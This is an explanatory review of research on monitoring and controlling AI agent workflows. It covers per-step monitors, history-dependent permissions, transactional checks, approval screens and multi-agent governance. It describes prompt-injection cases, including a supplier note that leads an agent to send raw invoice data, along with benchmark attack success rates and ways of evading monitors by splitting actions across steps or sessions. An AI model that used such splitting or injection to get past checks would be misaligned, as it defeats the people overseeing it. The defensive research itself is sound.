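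A recount has to make those judgments again. If a language model does the recount and resembles the models used in the earlier steps, it may make the same judgments. A recount is impossible if a step deleted the exceptions it dismissed instead of marking them. Kurady and colleagues propose a detector that keeps the full record and applies the four repairs, but they report no experiment. Their figures all come from worked examples, so nobody knows how often the detector would catch a violation or raise a false alarm.

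### What a monitor of one step can't see

A monitor that checks only the second laptop order receives the same data, 20 laptops for $24,000, whether or not there was a first order. Kurady and colleagues conclude that a monitor limited to one step has no signal, so making it more accurate can't help.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about any monitor that can't tell runs that break the policy from runs that obey it. Heng's theorem sets a similar limit on agents.

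"No signal" is a little too strong for real monitors. An order just $1,000 below the approval limit is mildly suspicious by itself, and a monitor could flag it, along with many honest orders of similar size. A monitor could also make the right decision at the second order if the company gave it the running total. Kurady and colleagues would call that a check on the whole run, because the total includes information from earlier steps. The argument therefore rules out only checks that lack the history, and the company can place a check that has it anywhere in the workflow.

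For the laptops, the accounts system could add up the month's orders from each supplier and require approval once the total reached $25,000. It would have to add and check in one step, as with the budget reservation. Deciding which orders to add together is harder. A supplier with two account names could have two totals, each below the limit. If the company grouped orders too broadly, a $1,000 order for cables would need the manager's approval because someone had bought $24,000 of laptops earlier that month.

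### Permissions that depend on what came before

Some forbidden results come from combining different actions, so there is no amount to total. An agent may need permission to read confidential files and to email people outside the company, but it shouldn't email them what those files contain.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, makes each permission depend on what the agents have already done in the session. An agent's scope has four parts,

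S = (R, A, D, X),

where R is the resources it may use, A the types of action, D the kinds of data, and X the combinations of actions that are forbidden. When one agent delegates to another, the new scope is

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The new agent gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes, but it inherits every forbidden combination from either one.

A gateway outside the model records the types of action used so far. If its list of forbidden pairs contains "read confidential file" and "send outside", the agent may do either one, and the gateway then refuses the other. Muruaga proves that this prevents every forbidden outcome if each outcome needs at least one pair on the list and the gateway handles requests one at a time. The proof relies on the gateway having already recorded the first action in a pair by the time the agent asks for the second. Pairs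 don't catch everything, so the system can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading a file, copying it into a new one and sending that to a colleague.

The system's protection depends on its list of restricted action pairs. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, the full list blocked all 544 attempted data thefts, but 39.9% succeeded when one pair was missing. The benchmark's other 510 attacks do direct harm, and 60.4% of them succeeded even with the full list because a single permitted action was enough. The system can also lift the restriction on a pair if the declared task explicitly calls for both actions, so an agent whose job is to email confidential accounts to an auditor may get no protection from that pair.

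Muruaga also tested the system on AgentDojo by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as if the attacker controlled the model. The system stopped every attempt to send data or money out. Without it, these attempts had succeeded 75% to 100% of the time, depending on the type. But the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell by 13.9 percentage points across 949 combinations of an ordinary task and an attack, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions.

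A comparison with Progent, which applies rules to individual tools, weakens the case for tracking history. With handwritten rules, Progent also stopped every attack in the areas compared, and agents completed about as many tasks. Combinations of steps can matter in principle, but stopping these attacks may not have required tracking earlier steps.

Bounded Agents wouldn't reliably catch the split laptop order either. It limits things like the number of irreversible effects, the depth of delegation and the cost of computing, but it has no limit on money spent. If the company classed orders as irreversible, a cap of one irreversible effect would stop a second laptop order, but it would also stop an unrelated order for keyboards. The system's history also covers only a single session, and the paper acknowledges that the system let through an attack Muruaga split across two.

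### Holding the effects and checking them together

Atomix holds emails until a transaction is ready to commit, but it doesn't check whether the actions make sense together. Cordon adds that check. In Chen and colleagues' example, an agent investigating a system failure reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes the log, and prepares a message to the team. All three steps are routine, but the message could reveal the key.

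Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction. It makes file changes in a temporary copy and holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. It also records which earlier results each result came from, so it can trace a message, for example, to a summary of a log containing a key. Before releasing anything, it checks the combined result against the user's request, the agent's authority and the company's policy. If the check fails, it discards the file changes and cancels the message.

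Because Cordon checks the effects together, it can also apply limits to the whole set. In one test, a cleanup command tried to delete files only from a folder where it was allowed to work, so it passed a check on location. Cordon counted the pending deletions, found that they exceeded the limit, and cancelled them all.

Chen and colleagues ran 45 risky workflows. Without protection, all 45 ended in a forbidden effect. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. However, the researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon was designed to catch, and wrote their own versions of the existing defences.

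All 45 workflows were risky, so the test couldn't produce a false alarm, and Chen and colleagues give no false alarm rate. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary tasks in subsets of two benchmarks. Agents completed 90.0% of the tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it on one benchmark, and 100% either way on the other. These results are reassuring, but they don't show how often Cordon would interrupt legitimate work involving secrets or large deletions. When a reviewer approved everything in the risky workflows, the average run took 31.35 seconds, up from 25.55.

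If both laptop orders were waiting in the outbox, Cordon could refuse them under a rule limiting their combined total, if someone had written one. But if the agent placed the second order the next day as a new task, Cordon would start a new transaction and check that order alone. To catch this, the company would still need to keep a running total across tasks.

### Showing the approver what an action completes

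Some combinations of permitted steps need a person's judgment. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks the user for permission to send the file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, so an ordinary approval screen gives the user no reason to refuse.

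Hossain and colleagues' screen shows the user's original restriction, the exact action and the history of the file. One statement just above the buttons connects them: the file was built from raw invoice rows, and approving would send it to the auditor. This isn't labeled a violation, and the user can open the records behind the statement. For the second laptop order, such a screen could show that approving it would bring the week's laptop purchases to $48,000. The company would first have to require approval for the second order.

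Kodathala and colleagues used only simulated approvers, but Hossain and colleagues tested four screens on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one screen, and half of the decisions were about requests that broke the user's restrictions.

| Screen | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
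| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further. After statistical adjustment, it did 7.9 percentage points better than the full log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Stating the effect made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps; people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. Even with the best screen, they approved nearly a quarter of the bad requests, although bad requests were far more common in the study than they would be at work.

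The screen also depends on software that finds the combined effect. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor caught 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and marked six as lacking enough evidence to decide. It raised five false alarms on 120 legitimate actions. At these rates, if one action in 100 were a violation, fewer than one alarm in five would be correct.

The monitor was tested as an automatic gate that also blocked uncertain cases. It cut the number of runs with a forbidden effect from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one model and from 58 to 7 with another. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. When the monitor received only part of the record, the completion rate for legitimate runs fell to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest that, instead of blocking uncertain cases, the system send them to a person and state what evidence is missing.

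### Who can see the whole?

All these methods need a record of the whole workflow, and no single organisation may have one. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, address this in a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. They sort systems into three levels by the minimum governance that the interacting agents share:

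- **Singular governance:** one organisation controls every agent and can require them all to use the same log.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations accept common rules, either by agreement or because a marketplace sets them. Each controls only its own agents.
- **Open environments:** agents meet strangers, and no authority can make everyone keep records or stop.

If the laptop company runs both ordering agents, it can total their orders before they go out. If an outside purchasing firm's agent places one of the orders instead, both firms might miss the total until the invoices arrive, unless they share a record. In an open environment, the company can still add up its own commitments, but it may be unable to tell whether two sellers are actually the same seller.

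Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations under common rules each sign the records of their own agents and combine them in a log that reveals tampering. Firms may also be able to look for patterns without sharing all their data. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the international payments network, 13 banks improved fraud detection without sharing customer data.

For now, much of this is preparation. Reid and colleagues found in consultations for the report that companies were running many agents but rarely connecting them on purpose.

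### Withdrawing authority halfway through

Separate records also make it harder to withdraw permission. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer authorizes an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, the buyer realizes she meant $10,000 and corrects the limit in the company's system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller's agent has accepted the deal, and the company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

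The agent should have checked its authority again before committing. Reid and colleagues also suggest that both sides confirm the terms and that the marketplace allow a cooling-off period. These steps would protect against the few purchases that go wrong, but would slow every purchase. Stopping the agent might not be enough if it has started others. The stop order has to reach them too, and a time limit on each agent is a backstop if it doesn't.

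### Who is responsible?

Reid and colleagues distinguish between which agent caused an outcome and who authorized that agent. Good records are usually enough to establish who authorized it, unless several people share an account or nobody logged whose task the agent was doing. Establishing which agent caused the outcome is harder, because the record may be incomplete, or may be complete and still not reveal the decisive step.

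Sometimes no single step is decisive, as Kurady and colleagues mean their insurance example to show. Reid and colleagues would attribute such an outcome to all the participating agents together, and would have organisations assign responsibility to a person or role in advance. The laptop company could make one manager answerable for total equipment spending, however many agents place the orders, which would give her a reason to ask for the running total.

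### What governments require and recommend

Reid and colleagues offer controls for organisations to choose from, including logs of the full chain of actions and human review of important ones. They also suggest limiting how many requests each reviewer handles and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Their report imposes no duties and makes no policy recommendations.

For guidance on controlling individual agents, Reid and colleagues refer readers to two government documents from 2026, Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* and *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Australia's signals intelligence agency released the second with partners in the Five Eyes, an alliance that includes the United States. Reid and colleagues cite Singapore's framework in support of mapping which data will cross between organisations and giving agents their own place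 in a company's identity system, instead of letting them borrow a user's login. Both measures would make records easier to trace to a responsible person.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is binding, but neither its record-keeping rule for credit assessment nor its two-person check of biometric matches covers an ordinary laptop purchase. Reid and colleagues suggest human review for purchases above a set value. If a company applied that threshold to each order separately, as the laptop company does, two orders of $24,000 would still avoid review.
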